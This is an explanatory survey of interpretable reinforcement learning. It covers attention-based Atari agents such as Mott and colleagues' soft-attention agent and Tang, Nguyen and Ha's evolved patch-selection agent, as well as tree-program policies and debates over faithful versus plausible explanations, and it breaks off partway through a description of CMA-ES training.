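# Interpretable reinforcement learning with attention-based agents and tree programs

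## Policies and the meanings of "interpretable"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such agents have outperformed human players at Go, chess and Atari video games. What an agent has learned is usually stored as the numerical weights of a neural network, and people cannot work out why the agent acts as it does by reading them. The goal of interpretable reinforcement learning is to produce agents whose decisions people can follow. Some of these agents process the screen image with an attention mechanism, which gives each region a weight that a person can display. Others choose actions using a short program of if-else rules that a person can read and change.

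### States, actions and returns

In a simplified version of Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, the agent moves a paddle up and down one edge of the screen, and a ball bounces between it and the opponent's paddle. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which here means the positions of the ball and both paddles and the direction the ball is moving. The *action* is up, down or stay. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which is +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses it and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. It may fix one action for each state or give each action a probability.

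Most moves in Pong earn nothing at once, and a good one pays off many steps later. The agent therefore learns to maximise the *return*, the total reward it collects, with later rewards usually counted for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point won fifty steps from now adds about 0.61 to the return. A *value function* gives the expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. The choice of action matters a great deal in a state where Q is 0.6 for "up" and −0.8 for "down", and not at all where all three actions have the same Q. Textbooks formalize this setup as a Markov decision process, which consists of the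 states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and often the discount factor. The agent does not know the probabilities or the reward function in advance and has to learn from experience.

An agent that plays the real Atari game receives a frame of 210 by 160 pixels, about 100,000 colour values, rather than the ball's position. A single frame does not show which way the ball is travelling. A policy network typically passes these values through convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and then through layers that combine all the resulting values into a score for each action. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that this design works very well but notes that it makes it hard to understand what information the network uses or why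 it makes mistakes. No single weight represents the ball, and an engineer can compute the action for any frame and still not know whether the paddle moved because of the ball, the opponent's paddle or the digits of the score.

The question remains even when an agent scores highly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between the number that a learning system optimises and what people want from it in use. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, extends this point to agents, whose return may leave out the costs of deployment because those costs are hard or impossible to write as a formula. Bekkemoen also describes an image classifier that could choose its label from a watermark on the picture. A *shortcut* is a cue of this kind, which goes with success in training but is not what the task is about.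 A Pong agent might rely on one too, and nobody could tell from its score as long as the game stayed the same.

### Objects and trees

One remedy starts by replacing the pixel input with an *object-centric state*, which lists the objects in the scene and their positions. For example, the list might have the ball at (80, 45) and the paddle at (140, 60). Either the game supplies the list or a separate program extracts it from the image.

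A *decision tree* is a set of yes-or-no tests in which each answer leads to another test or to an action. Written as code it becomes a *tree program*. In the example below, "gap" is the height of the ball above the paddle:

```
if ball_moving_away:
    return STAY
else:
    if gap > 2:
        return UP
    else:
        if gap < -2:
            return DOWN
        else:
            return STAY
```

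These rules are an illustration and would not play Pong especially well, but they are a complete policy.

### What the word covers

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers claimed their models were interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word referred to several different ideas. This has not changed much in ten years. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of regression and classification models, also calls the concept ill-defined and still uses Lipton's categories.

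In the least demanding sense, an agent is interpretable if people can see which inputs it uses. Mott and colleagues mean roughly this when they write that the output of their attention mechanism allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent". For Pong, the display might be a frame with a bright patch over the ball. The patch shows where the information came from but not what the agent did with it, so it is equally consistent with a policy that chases the ball and one that runs away from it.

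*Simulatability* is a much stricter requirement. A policy is simulatable if a person can take the input and work out the action by hand in reasonable time. The Pong rules easily meet this requirement, since no action takes more than three tests. Lipton noted that for trees, simulatability can refer to either the size of the whole model or the work needed for one output, and the size can grow much faster. A full tree twenty tests deep has over a million endpoints, yet any single action takes only twenty comparisons. A person could check one decision in a minute or two without understanding the whole policy. Lipton therefore denied that trees, rule lists or linear models are inherently interpretable, and a deep tree may well be less transparent than a compact neural network. What counts as "reasonable" time is subjective. Lipton suggested that the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity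 to several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range for researchers trying to measure interpretability.

Simulatability is one form of what Lipton calls *transparency*, which means some understanding of how a model works. Another is *decomposability*, which holds when each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. (Lipton also counts algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution. Deep learning lacks this, and so does any agent whose training depends on deep learning.) The Pong rules are decomposable because the input "gap" means something. If they tested the thirty-seventh output of a neural network, they would be just as short and a reader could still do the arithmetic, but nobody could say what the tests were about.

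This matters more for agents than for most models, because an agent has to perceive before it decides. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) see little point in asking whether a whole reinforcement learning system is simulatable, and prefer to ask it of each component: the inputs, the models of the environment and the reward, and the rule that picks the action. By that standard, a tree program fed by a neural object detector has a transparent decision rule and an opaque input. The reader can follow every step from the objects' positions to the action, but has to trust that the detector got the positions right.

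People also call a policy interpretable because they can check and change it. Glanois and colleagues argue that engineers can inspect a transparent system before deployment to check that its decisions rest on meaningful relations and not on spurious features, and can debug and correct it more easily. In the Pong rules, the first test guarantees that the paddle never moves while the ball is travelling away, even in states that no test game reached. A reader can also tell, without running the program, that changing each 2 to a 4 makes the paddle tolerate a wider miss. An attention map has no rules to edit in this way. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) report editing tree policies to correct misaligned behaviour on Atari games.

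### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A developer can build a policy that people can read (*intrinsic* interpretability) or train an opaque one and explain it later (*post-hoc* interpretability). Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a passive quality of a model and "explainability" for an active operation on a finished one. Bekkemoen keeps this contrast but notes that authors often use the two words interchangeably, and sorts 189 studies into interpretable agents, intrinsic explainability and post-hoc explainability. The most recent large review, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), covers more than 250 papers, finds no consensus on how to classify them, and uses "explanation" for both kinds of interpretability.

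The surveys also distinguish *local* explanations, which concern one decision, from *global* ones, which concern the whole policy. An attention map is local because it describes a single frame. A tree program is global, but it also provides local explanations, since a reader can trace the path that led to a particular action.

Attention-based agents fit this scheme badly. Mott and colleagues call their agent interpretable, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) places it among methods that "do not learn an interpretable policy" and instead generate explanations of single actions. The survey lists the agent's attention maps as a type of saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Both descriptions have some merit. Researchers make ordinary saliency maps by probing a trained network from outside, for example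 by blurring a patch of the image and measuring how much the policy changes. Attention weights, by contrast, are part of the computation the agent needs in order to act. But the information they let through then enters an ordinary recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps and is as hard to interpret as any other recurrent network.

Trees can also be hard to classify. Many come from distillation, in which a simpler policy learns to imitate a trained neural network, called the teacher. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a single readable policy and 34 that learn a readable surrogate for an opaque one, half of them trees. He places the programs of Kohler and colleagues with the surrogates. A distilled tree is the policy if the developer runs it in place of the teacher. If the teacher still chooses the actions, the tree is an explanation of it, and Milani and colleagues point out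 that the reader then understands the approximation and not the original.

### Faithful and plausible

Any explanation of a policy, other than the policy itself, can be wrong even if it is convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausible* explanations, which people find convincing, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind the model's decision.

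Lipton had already described a case from reinforcement learning in which an explanation may not reflect how the agent decides. Krening and colleagues (2016) trained one model to choose actions and a second model to put the strategy into words. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its training rewarded sentences that a human player would be likely to produce. Such sentences can sound right whatever the first model is doing. Milani and colleagues warn against such rationalisations because they can raise people's trust in an agent without being based on how it decides.

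An explanation can also be faithful without being convincing. A printout of every multiplication a Pong network performs between the frame and the action would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would feel they understood the network after reading it. If the network steered by the digits of the score, a correct report of this would strike most readers as mistaken.

An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions about a text and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It actually highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude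 that neither users' performance nor their opinion of an explanation can measure faithfulness. The argument seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who judges attention maps by eye. A map that highlights the ball and the paddle looks good because a human player would look there, which makes the map plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful.

They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn", because every explanation simplifies and so loses something, and somebody who looks hard enough will find an input on which it fails. They consider it more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which task and over which inputs. For a distilled tree, one partial answer is its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it chooses the same action as the teacher network.

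### Three positions

Mott and colleagues argue that attention reveals what the agent uses, because all visual information must pass through a narrow channel, or *bottleneck*, before the agent acts. Regions with attention weights near zero contribute almost nothing to what passes through, so what the agent sees must come from the bright areas of the attention map. They claim that their method gives more assurance than other saliency methods that the attended regions cause the actions, but they concede that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

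The case for tree programs, such as those of Kohler and colleagues, is that a readable program is its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe the policy. This holds only if the agent actually runs that program and the names of its inputs are accurate.

Jacovi and Goldberg would accept neither without verification. They argue that someone still has to verify the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable", and they cite attention as a mechanism that was given this label and later doubted. On this view, any explanation is a hypothesis until it is tested. It predicts what will happen under an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the input, the environment or the model. If a Pong agent really gets its information from the bright patch on the ball, then erasing the ball should change what the paddle does, and erasing the score should not.

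## Soft attention as a view of what the agent uses

How much a viewer can learn from a bright patch over the ball depends on how the agent produces it. Mott and colleagues used *soft attention*, in which the policy receives a weighted average of what the network has computed at all locations, with weights that add up to 1. *Hard attention* instead uses only one location.

Four years earlier, Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues had tried both kinds on five Atari games in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2015). They started from the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates Q for every action, and added an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. Their agent divided the screen into 7 by 7 locations and passed one weighted average to the LSTM. With soft attention it scored 7,263 on Seaquest, where a plain DQN scored 1,284, but on Breakout it scored 11 and the DQN scored 241. They expected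 attention to add "some degree of interpretability", since they could display the regions the agent was focusing on. Mott and colleagues kept the basic idea and gave the agent a finer grid, four attention maps at a time and an explicit code for position.

### From the frame to the action

The first part of the agent is the *vision core*, two convolutional layers followed by a convolutional LSTM. It turns each 210 by 160 frame into a 27 by 20 grid of cells, each with 128 numbers, or channels. Because the convolutional LSTM has a memory, a cell can hold information about movement that a single frame does not show.

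The agent then splits the 128 numbers. Eight of them form the cell's *key*, which helps determine how much weight the cell gets. The other 120 form its *value*, the content the policy receives in proportion to that weight.

An average has no record of where its parts came from. If the ball moved from the left of the screen to the right and its value stayed the same, the average over all cells would stay the same too. Mott and colleagues therefore attach a *spatial basis* to each key and each value. This is a set of 64 numbers that depend only on the cell's position and never change from frame to frame. A typical one is the product of two waves, one running down the grid and one across it:

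S(i, j) = cos(πui/h) × cos(πvj/w)

Here i and j are the cell's row and column, h and w are the height and width of the grid, and u and v are the frequencies of the two waves. Low-frequency waves distinguish the top of the screen from the bottom, and higher-frequency waves distinguish nearby cells. Four cosine and four sine waves in each direction give 8 × 8 = 64 products. A key now has 72 numbers and a value has 184.

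The agent also needs something to compare the keys with. A small network takes the memory of the *policy LSTM*, the recurrent network that will choose the action, as it stood after the previous step. From this it computes four *queries* of 72 numbers each. Nothing from the current frame enters the queries, so the agent has settled what to look for before the new frame arrives. The attention mechanism then performs three operations for each query q:

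logit(i) = Σ q(c) × K(i, c), summed over the 72 channels c

weight(i) = exp(logit(i)) / Σ exp(logit(j)), summed over all 540 cells j

answer(c) = Σ weight(i) × V(i, c), summed over all 540 cells i

The first line is an inner product, which is large when the query and the cell's key K match. The second is the *softmax* function, which turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are the attention map. The third line averages the values V using those weights to give the *answer*. A query, its map and its answer make up one *attention head*.

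The four answers go through a small network into the policy LSTM, along with the four queries, the previous action and the previous reward. The LSTM's output determines the probability of each action and the estimate V(s) of the expected return. Every operation is differentiable, so training the policy also trains the attention, without anyone labelling the ball or the ghosts.

### A four-cell example

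Suppose the screen has only four cells, with the ball at the top left, a paddle at the top right and the bottom two empty. Each key has one channel for "ball" and one for "paddle", and the query is (3, 1), which matches the ball strongly and the paddle weakly. Each value contains an object's speed, its height (1 for the top row) and its side (1 for the right column). The channels in a trained network rarely have such clear meanings.

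| Cell | Contents | Key | Logit | Weight | Value (speed, height, side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | ball | 1, 0 | 3 | 0.81 | 4, 1, 0 |
| Top right | paddle | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Bottom left | empty | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom right | empty | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0, 0, 1 |

The exponentials of the logits are 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 24.8, gives the weights. The answer is then

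speed = 0.81 × 4 + 0.11 × 2 = 3.46

height = 0.81 × 1 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.92

side = 0.11 × 1 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.15

The policy LSTM receives only these three numbers. They are close to the ball's value of (4, 1, 0), but they also include some of the paddle's value. From the answer alone, the LSTM can't distinguish a fast ball mixed with a slow paddle from a single ball moving at 3.46.

If all four logits were equal, every weight would be 0.25 and the answer would be (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), which describes an object in the middle of the screen, where there is none. If the query were doubled to (6, 2), the ball's weight would rise to 0.98 and the answer would be (3.95, 1.00, 0.02). An agent that needs the ball's exact position therefore earns more reward if it learns queries that concentrate the weight on the ball.

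### Why the bottleneck makes the map informative

This pressure towards concentration is central to Mott and colleagues' case. They call the sum over locations "a severe spatial bottleneck", which forces the agent to form its maps so that the sum does not blur the information. The vision core produces 540 × 120 = 64,800 content numbers per frame, but the four answers together contain only 736. Only the previous action and the previous reward reach the policy LSTM from outside without passing through the attention. They therefore claim that what the agent sees must come from the bright areas. There is no such guarantee for an ordinary convolutional agent, because every location has a path to the output.

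They also point out that an agent may act on the *absence* of an object, which saliency maps made by blurring the image cannot reveal. If the agent checks an empty patch of screen and moves because no bullet is there, blurring the patch changes nothing, since it was already blank. An attention map can still be bright over that patch.

The guarantee is weaker than it first appears because the map shows only weights, while a cell's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. In the example, an empty-looking cell with weight 0.04 would add 2 to the speed if its value were 50. Mott and colleagues checked for this by rerunning trained agents with the small weights set to zero, and scores stayed broadly similar.

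A diffuse map can also carry precise information. Mott and colleagues found that some heads were sharply peaked and others spread out, and they note that the sum keeps the channels separate. Suppose the ball affects only channel 1 and the paddle only channel 2. Equal weights then scale both signals down to a quarter without mixing them. An even map therefore doesn't mean that the agent has learned nothing specific from it.

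Finally, a cell can hold information from outside its own part of the screen. Cells lie 8 pixels apart, but the two convolutional layers give each one information from a 20 by 20 pixel patch. The convolutional LSTM then mixes each cell with its neighbours and can carry information further at every step. A bright cell therefore shows where on the grid the policy got its information, but the object it describes may be some distance away.

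### Looking for a thing or at a place

Each key has a content part and a position part, so each query does too. A query with zeros in the position part works like the question "where is the ball?", and the policy can read the location from the position channels of the answer. A query with zeros in the content part works like "what is at the top left?", and the policy can read what is there from the content channels. A query can also combine both parts, as in "find enemies in the top left corner".

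Mott and colleagues separate the two by splitting the logit of each cell into a sum:

logit(i) = what(i) + where(i)

The "what" term is the inner product of the query's content part with the 8 content channels of the key, and the "where" term is the inner product of its position part with the spatial basis. The labels can be confusing, since the question "where is the ball?" has a large "what" term. They colour a cell red if "what" is larger, blue if "where" is larger and white if the two are equal. The colour reaches full strength when the terms differ by log 10, about 2.3. Because the softmax takes the exponential of the logit, the larger term then multiplies the cell's unnormalised weight by ten times as much as the smaller one does. They also scale the colour by the cell's attention weight so that unattended parts of the screen don't light up.

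In Enduro, a driving game, the maps differ from head to head. One head scans the horizon with a mixed query and turns red as it picks up and follows an approaching car. Another is mostly blue and stays on the road just in front of the player, whatever is there. A third, mostly red, follows the player's own car and the score.

The colours can mislead because softmax weights depend only on differences between cells. Suppose the "what" term is 5 in every cell and the "where" terms are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The constant 5 cancels, so the weights are again 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04 and depend only on position. Yet the whole map is red, because "what" exceeds "where" in every cell. The Enduro colours fit what the heads appear to be doing, which suggests the problem isn't serious there, but a colour alone doesn't establish which part of the query moved the attention.

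### Strategies read from the maps

Mott and colleagues laid the attention maps over recordings of play and found a few patterns that recurred across games. The most common was tracking. In most games, some heads stay on the player's character, and others follow enemies, power-ups or the score.

Attention on the score is hard to interpret. Mott and colleagues explain that the score matters for the value function, but the same LSTM output produces both the value estimate and the action, and the attention map does not distinguish between them. If the map highlights the score in Pong, the agent may be using it only to predict how the game will end, while choosing how to move the paddle from the ball alone.

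In Ms Pacman and Alien, whose mazes are seen from above, the bright region stretches out from the player along the corridors. Mott and colleagues interpret this as scanning possible future paths for ghosts or enemies. When a ghost lies on the path, the attention moves to another path or the agent takes a different one. They call this forward planning. The maps show that the agent collects information from places it has not yet reached, in an order that follows the maze. It is harder to tell whether the agent compares alternative routes before it moves, because a simple learned habit of checking corridors and turning away from ghosts would look much the same.

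They call a third pattern a "trip wire". In Space Invaders, attention rests on two spots that follow the player's ship, one on either side. When a bullet crosses one of them, the ship moves away. In Breakout, the pattern has two stages: attention first spreads around the ball, then narrows to a short line on its course. Once the ball crosses the line, the paddle moves towards it. The trip wire lies far enough from the player to leave time to react.

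The trip wires are probably the best example of what the method can reveal. An engineer who looked only at the objects on the screen would have no reason to examine an empty spot beside the ship. The description is also specific enough to test, since it implies that a bullet that never crosses the spot should not trigger the dodge. Mott and colleagues did some tests of whether attended regions cause actions, including one in which they pasted an extra fish into Seaquest, but the evidence for the scanning and the trip wires comes mainly from watching the recordings.

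### Scores on 57 games

An interpretable agent that played badly would be of limited use, so Mott and colleagues compared theirs with two agents that had no attention bottleneck. Both used a deeper convolutional network, and one had an LSTM on top. Atari results usually come as *human-normalised* scores:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human tester gets 100%. Over 57 games, with a separate agent trained for each, the attention agent reached a median of 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for the feedforward baseline and 45.0% for the LSTM baseline. The means were 1,649.0% for the attention agent, 1,479.5% for the feedforward baseline and 1,222.0% for the LSTM baseline. These figures date from 2019 and matter now mainly as evidence that the bottleneck did not have to reduce performance.

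The feedforward agent is a more demanding comparison than the LSTM baseline. The LSTM did very well on some games, such as Breakout (2,917.4%), but failed almost completely on others, such as Pong (2.0%) and Ms Pacman (6.4%). Its low median is probably due more to failed training runs than to any general disadvantage of agents without attention.

The attention agent also did badly on some games. On Chopper Command it scored 12.3%, while the feedforward baseline scored 5,885.2% and the LSTM baseline 8,622.1%. On Battle Zone it scored 2.1% against 151.9% and 216.2%, even though this was one of the six games that Mott and colleagues used to choose the training settings. On Kangaroo it scored 0.6%, while both baselines scored above 170%. Explaining these failures would have been an obvious use for the attention maps, but the analysis concentrates on games that the agent plays well.

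### What the top-down queries contribute

Machine-learning researchers borrow the distinction between *bottom-up* and *top-down* attention from the study of human vision. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines bottom-up attention as driven by properties of the input, such as bright colours or movement, and top-down attention as guided by goals or prior knowledge. Mott and colleagues classify their agent's attention as top-down because its queries come from the policy LSTM's memory.

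To find out whether this matters, they trained two bottom-up variants on seven games for two billion frames each. The fixed-query variant learns its queries during training and then uses the same ones in every situation. The key-norm variant has no queries and weights each cell by the size of its key. The human-normalised scores were:

| Game | Top-down | Fixed query | Key norm |
|---|---|---|---|
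| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms Pacman | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

Mott and colleagues report median scores of 541.1% for the top-down agent, 274.7% for the fixed-query variant and 274.5% for the key-norm variant. They describe a significant drop on six of the seven games, but the three agents tie on Enduro in their figures, which leaves five. Both variants' medians are their Enduro scores, so comparing medians sets the top-down agent's score on a typical game against the variants' scores on the one game where all three tie. The individual games are better evidence for the top-down agent, which scores roughly 1.5 to 6 times as much as the variants on the five games it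 wins.

On Seaquest, the fixed-query variant scored about fifty times as much as the top-down agent. Mott and colleagues suggest that the game requires little sequential decision-making because enemies appear in a very regular pattern. That may be true, but the top-down agent scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the main comparison and only 28.2% in this one, and they give no reason for the gap. If two training runs of the same design can differ by a factor of nearly twenty, results from seven games are modest evidence.

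The ablation measured performance, so it does not show that top-down maps are easier to interpret. Bottom-up attention can produce very readable maps. *Multi-focus Attention Network for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Lee and Zhang, 2017) gave an agent two attention layers with fixed, learned queries. The agent had to visit four waypoints in order on an 8 by 8 grid. In every training run, one layer attended mainly to the next waypoint and the other to the agent itself. Fixed queries were probably enough because the image showed the order, with earlier waypoints in darker colours. The aim was faster learning. The agent came close to the best possible score after 57 epochs, compared with 95 for an agent with a single attention layer.

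### Attention agents since 2025

The assumption that attention makes agents easier to understand is still common. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes better interpretability in its definition of attention-based methods. However, researchers who display attention maps make quite different claims about them.

*LaST-R1* (2026) makes a stronger claim than Mott and colleagues do. It compares a robot-arm policy's attention before and after reinforcement learning, and finds that the focus shifts from the object the arm is handling to the place where the object should go. It concludes that training "successfully aligns internal visual cognition with precise physical execution", which is a lot to infer from attention maps of four representative trajectories.

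Nishimoto and Matsubara (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, apply attention to objects instead of grid cells. Their network first separates the image into a few *slots*, each meant to describe one object, and the policy attends to these slots. A viewer no longer has to guess whether a bright cell refers to the ball or to the wall behind it. They say that the attention weights reveal "human-interpretable causal influences" on the agent's actions. But by "causality" they mean dependencies between the network's inputs and outputs, and they state that they don't mean it in the sense of causal inference. The weights alone therefore don't predict what the agent would do if someone removed an object.

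Other recent work is more cautious. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026), also on robot manipulation, presents its heatmaps as "a qualitative diagnostic rather than a causal attribution". *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, calls attention weights "a natural first layer of attribution" and causal methods a stronger form of interpretability.

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) has a section on attention "as representation, not explanation", and uses attention to compare driving agents trained with different rewards. In dangerous moments, an agent penalized for near-collisions gave each nearby road user 5 to 8 times as much attention as each piece of the road map. An agent without the penalty gave about as much attention to each point of its planned route as to each road user. Comparing agents this way is less demanding than using attention to explain a single action, because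 it requires only that a change in training shows up as a change in attention.

The training signal also affects what an attention map can mean. In *FLEET*, Gottwald, Schier and colleagues (2026) built a driving agent for event cameras, which report changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of whole frames. Its attention uses the familiar combination of a fixed set of learned queries, a wave-based code for position and a softmax-weighted sum. Only the error in predicting the return trains this part of the network, because they block the policy's training signal from reaching it. The attention therefore learns to select what helps forecast the return. The policy has to steer with that selection, and some of it may be irrelevant to steering, although they write that the model "learns to attend solely to control-relevant dynamics".

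*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) is the most direct challenge to Mott and colleagues from other research on attention. Pham and Cangelosi object that four heads can give inconsistent pictures of one decision, and that the attention maps do not line up with the objects on the screen. The maps are misaligned because convolutional layers usually examine overlapping windows. One object can then appear in several cells of the coarse grid, and stretching that grid to screen size shifts the bright areas. They derive a formula for this shift, which is zero when the windows do not overlap.

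Their agent therefore starts with non-overlapping windows and computes a single attention map from their output. It multiplies the features in each cell by the cell's weight, then passes the whole grid to ordinary layers with overlapping windows, which recover some of the learning efficiency lost in the first stage. They tested it on 57 Atari games and report accurate, consistent and highly understandable maps for all of them.

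The change improves the alignment but makes the original argument less persuasive. Mott and colleagues sum the weighted cells, so the policy never receives the grid. Pham and Cangelosi keep the grid and only scale down most of its cells. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, and later layers can amplify a weak signal as long as it keeps its own position in the grid. A dark region on their attention map may therefore still affect the action.

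## Evolved agents that act on ten image patches

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) present an agent that ranks 529 small patches of the screen, keeps the top ten and passes only their positions to the network that chooses the action. It discards the dark regions of the attention map, whereas Pham and Cangelosi scale them down. This is hard attention with ten locations instead of one. Tang, Nguyen and Ha compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people who concentrate on one thing miss another in plain sight, and they describe the resulting policies as "directly interpretable in pixel space".

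### From a frame to twenty numbers

The agent first shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 pixels and scales the red, green and blue values to between 0 and 1. A 7 by 7 pixel window then slides across the image in steps of 4 pixels. It fits 23 times in each direction, since (96 − 7)/4 + 1 = 23.25, rounded down, and 23 × 23 gives 529 patches. Neighbouring patches overlap by three pixels, and each patch is a list of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers.

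Two small linear layers turn every patch into a key K and a query Q of four numbers each. Mott and colleagues' agent computes its queries from the policy's memory, but here both keys and queries come from the current frame. This is *self-attention*, the operation at the centre of the transformer networks behind current language models. It leads to three calculations:

score(i, j) = K(i) · Q(j) / √147

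vote(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, m)), summed over all 529 patches m

importance(j) = Σ vote(i, j), summed over all 529 patches i

The division by √147 keeps the scores from becoming too large. The second line applies the softmax to each row of a 529 by 529 matrix, so every row adds up to 1. Tang and colleagues interpret this as an election in which each patch can split one vote among all the patches, including itself. The third line adds up each column to get the votes a patch received, which are its importance. The importances total 529, so they average 1.

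The agent sorts the patches by importance and keeps the first ten. Tang and colleagues leave out the next step of ordinary self-attention, which uses the matrix to average the patches' contents. Instead, the agent looks up the row and column of each chosen patch's centre, scales these to between 0 and 1, and passes the resulting 20 numbers to an LSTM with 16 units, whose output determines the action. Tang and colleagues chose positions for simplicity, and note that an agent could also pass on a patch's colours or the output of convolutional layers.

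The attention module has no positional encoding, so it ranks patches only by their colours, while the LSTM receives positions but not colours. The LSTM can still act sensibly because the two evolve together. If the attention module reliably picks the road's edge, the LSTM can treat every position it receives as a point on that edge.

The web version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* describes this attention as bottom-up, because the LSTM sends nothing back to the attention module. The same frame always produces the same ten patches, regardless of earlier frames. To explain why a patch was bright, a viewer needs to consider only the frame and the two small layers, which is simpler than in Mott and colleagues' agent.

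### A vote among three patches

Suppose the image has only three patches, which show grass, the edge of the road and a red-and-white corner marker. To shorten the arithmetic, let keys and queries have two numbers each and leave out the division by √147. The queries are (0, 0) for the grass, (1, 0) for the edge and (0, 1) for the marker. A patch's score is the first number in its key under the edge's query, the second number under the marker's query, and always 0 under the grass's query.

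| Voting patch | Key | Exponentials of the scores | Vote for grass | Vote for edge | Vote for marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.69, 1.95 | 1, 2, 7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Edge | 0, 0.69 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Marker | 0.69, 0.69 | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Importance** | | | **0.55** | **0.85** | **1.60** |

An agent that keeps one patch keeps the marker. If the marker's centre is at (0.3, 0.6), the LSTM receives only those two numbers, with no information about what the patch shows or how close the vote was. An agent that keeps two patches would pass on four numbers, with the marker's coordinates first. Neither agent keeps the grass patch, although it cast the largest single vote for the marker.

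### Counting the parameters

The agent has 3,667 learnable parameters. Each of the two linear layers has 592, made up of 147 × 4 weights and 4 biases. The LSTM and its output layer have the other 2,483, which Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, split into 2,432 for the LSTM and 51 for the output layer. An LSTM has four sets of weights, each connecting 20 inputs and 16 memory units to 16 units, which gives 4 × 16 × 36 = 2,304 weights, plus 128 biases. The output layer has 16 × 3 weights and 3 biases.

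592 + 592 + 2,483 = 3,667

Tang and colleagues compare their agent with three main baselines. The *world model* agent has a large network that learns to compress frames and predict what comes next, and a small controller that is then trained on the compressed frames. The *genetic algorithm* (GA) agent has the same architecture, but evolution trains all of it at once. The third agent uses *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The world model and GA agents have 4,733,485 parameters, and the PPO agent has 445,955.

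Tang and colleagues claim "at least 1000x fewer parameters than existing methods". This is true of the first two methods, where the ratio is about 1,290, but the PPO agent is only about 120 times as large. Nearly all of the world model's parameters are for perception, and its controller has 867, fewer than the 2,432 in the LSTM here. Even at that size, the LSTM isn't simulatable, so the agent is interpretable only in the sense that people can see which inputs it uses.

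### Training without gradients

Gradient training adjusts each parameter according to how a slight change in it would affect the outcome. This doesn't work for the attention module because the module sorts patches and discards some of them. In the three-patch example, a slight change to a key might raise the marker's importance from 1.60 to 1.61. The marker still ranks above the edge, so the LSTM receives the same coordinates and the action is the same. The gradient is therefore zero and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the key. If a larger change let the edge overtake the marker, the coordinates would jump to another part of the screen, and the gradient is undefined at the jump. Mott and colleagues avoid the problem because their weighted average changes smoothly with every weight.

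The obstacle isn't absolute. *LookWhere?* (2025) describes an image-recognition method, Differentiable Patch Selection, that replaces the hard cut-off with a differentiable version and trains the whole system by gradients. Tang and colleagues instead chose a training method that never needs a gradient, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It treats the whole agent as a list of numbers θ and repeatedly draws candidate lists from a normal distribution. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025), which uses CMA-ES because its own policy is discontinuous, gives the sampling rule as

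θ(i) ~ N(μ, σ²C)

where μ is the mean of the distribution, σ is the step size and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the parameters vary together. Each generation then has four steps:

1. Draw 256 candidate agents from the distribution.
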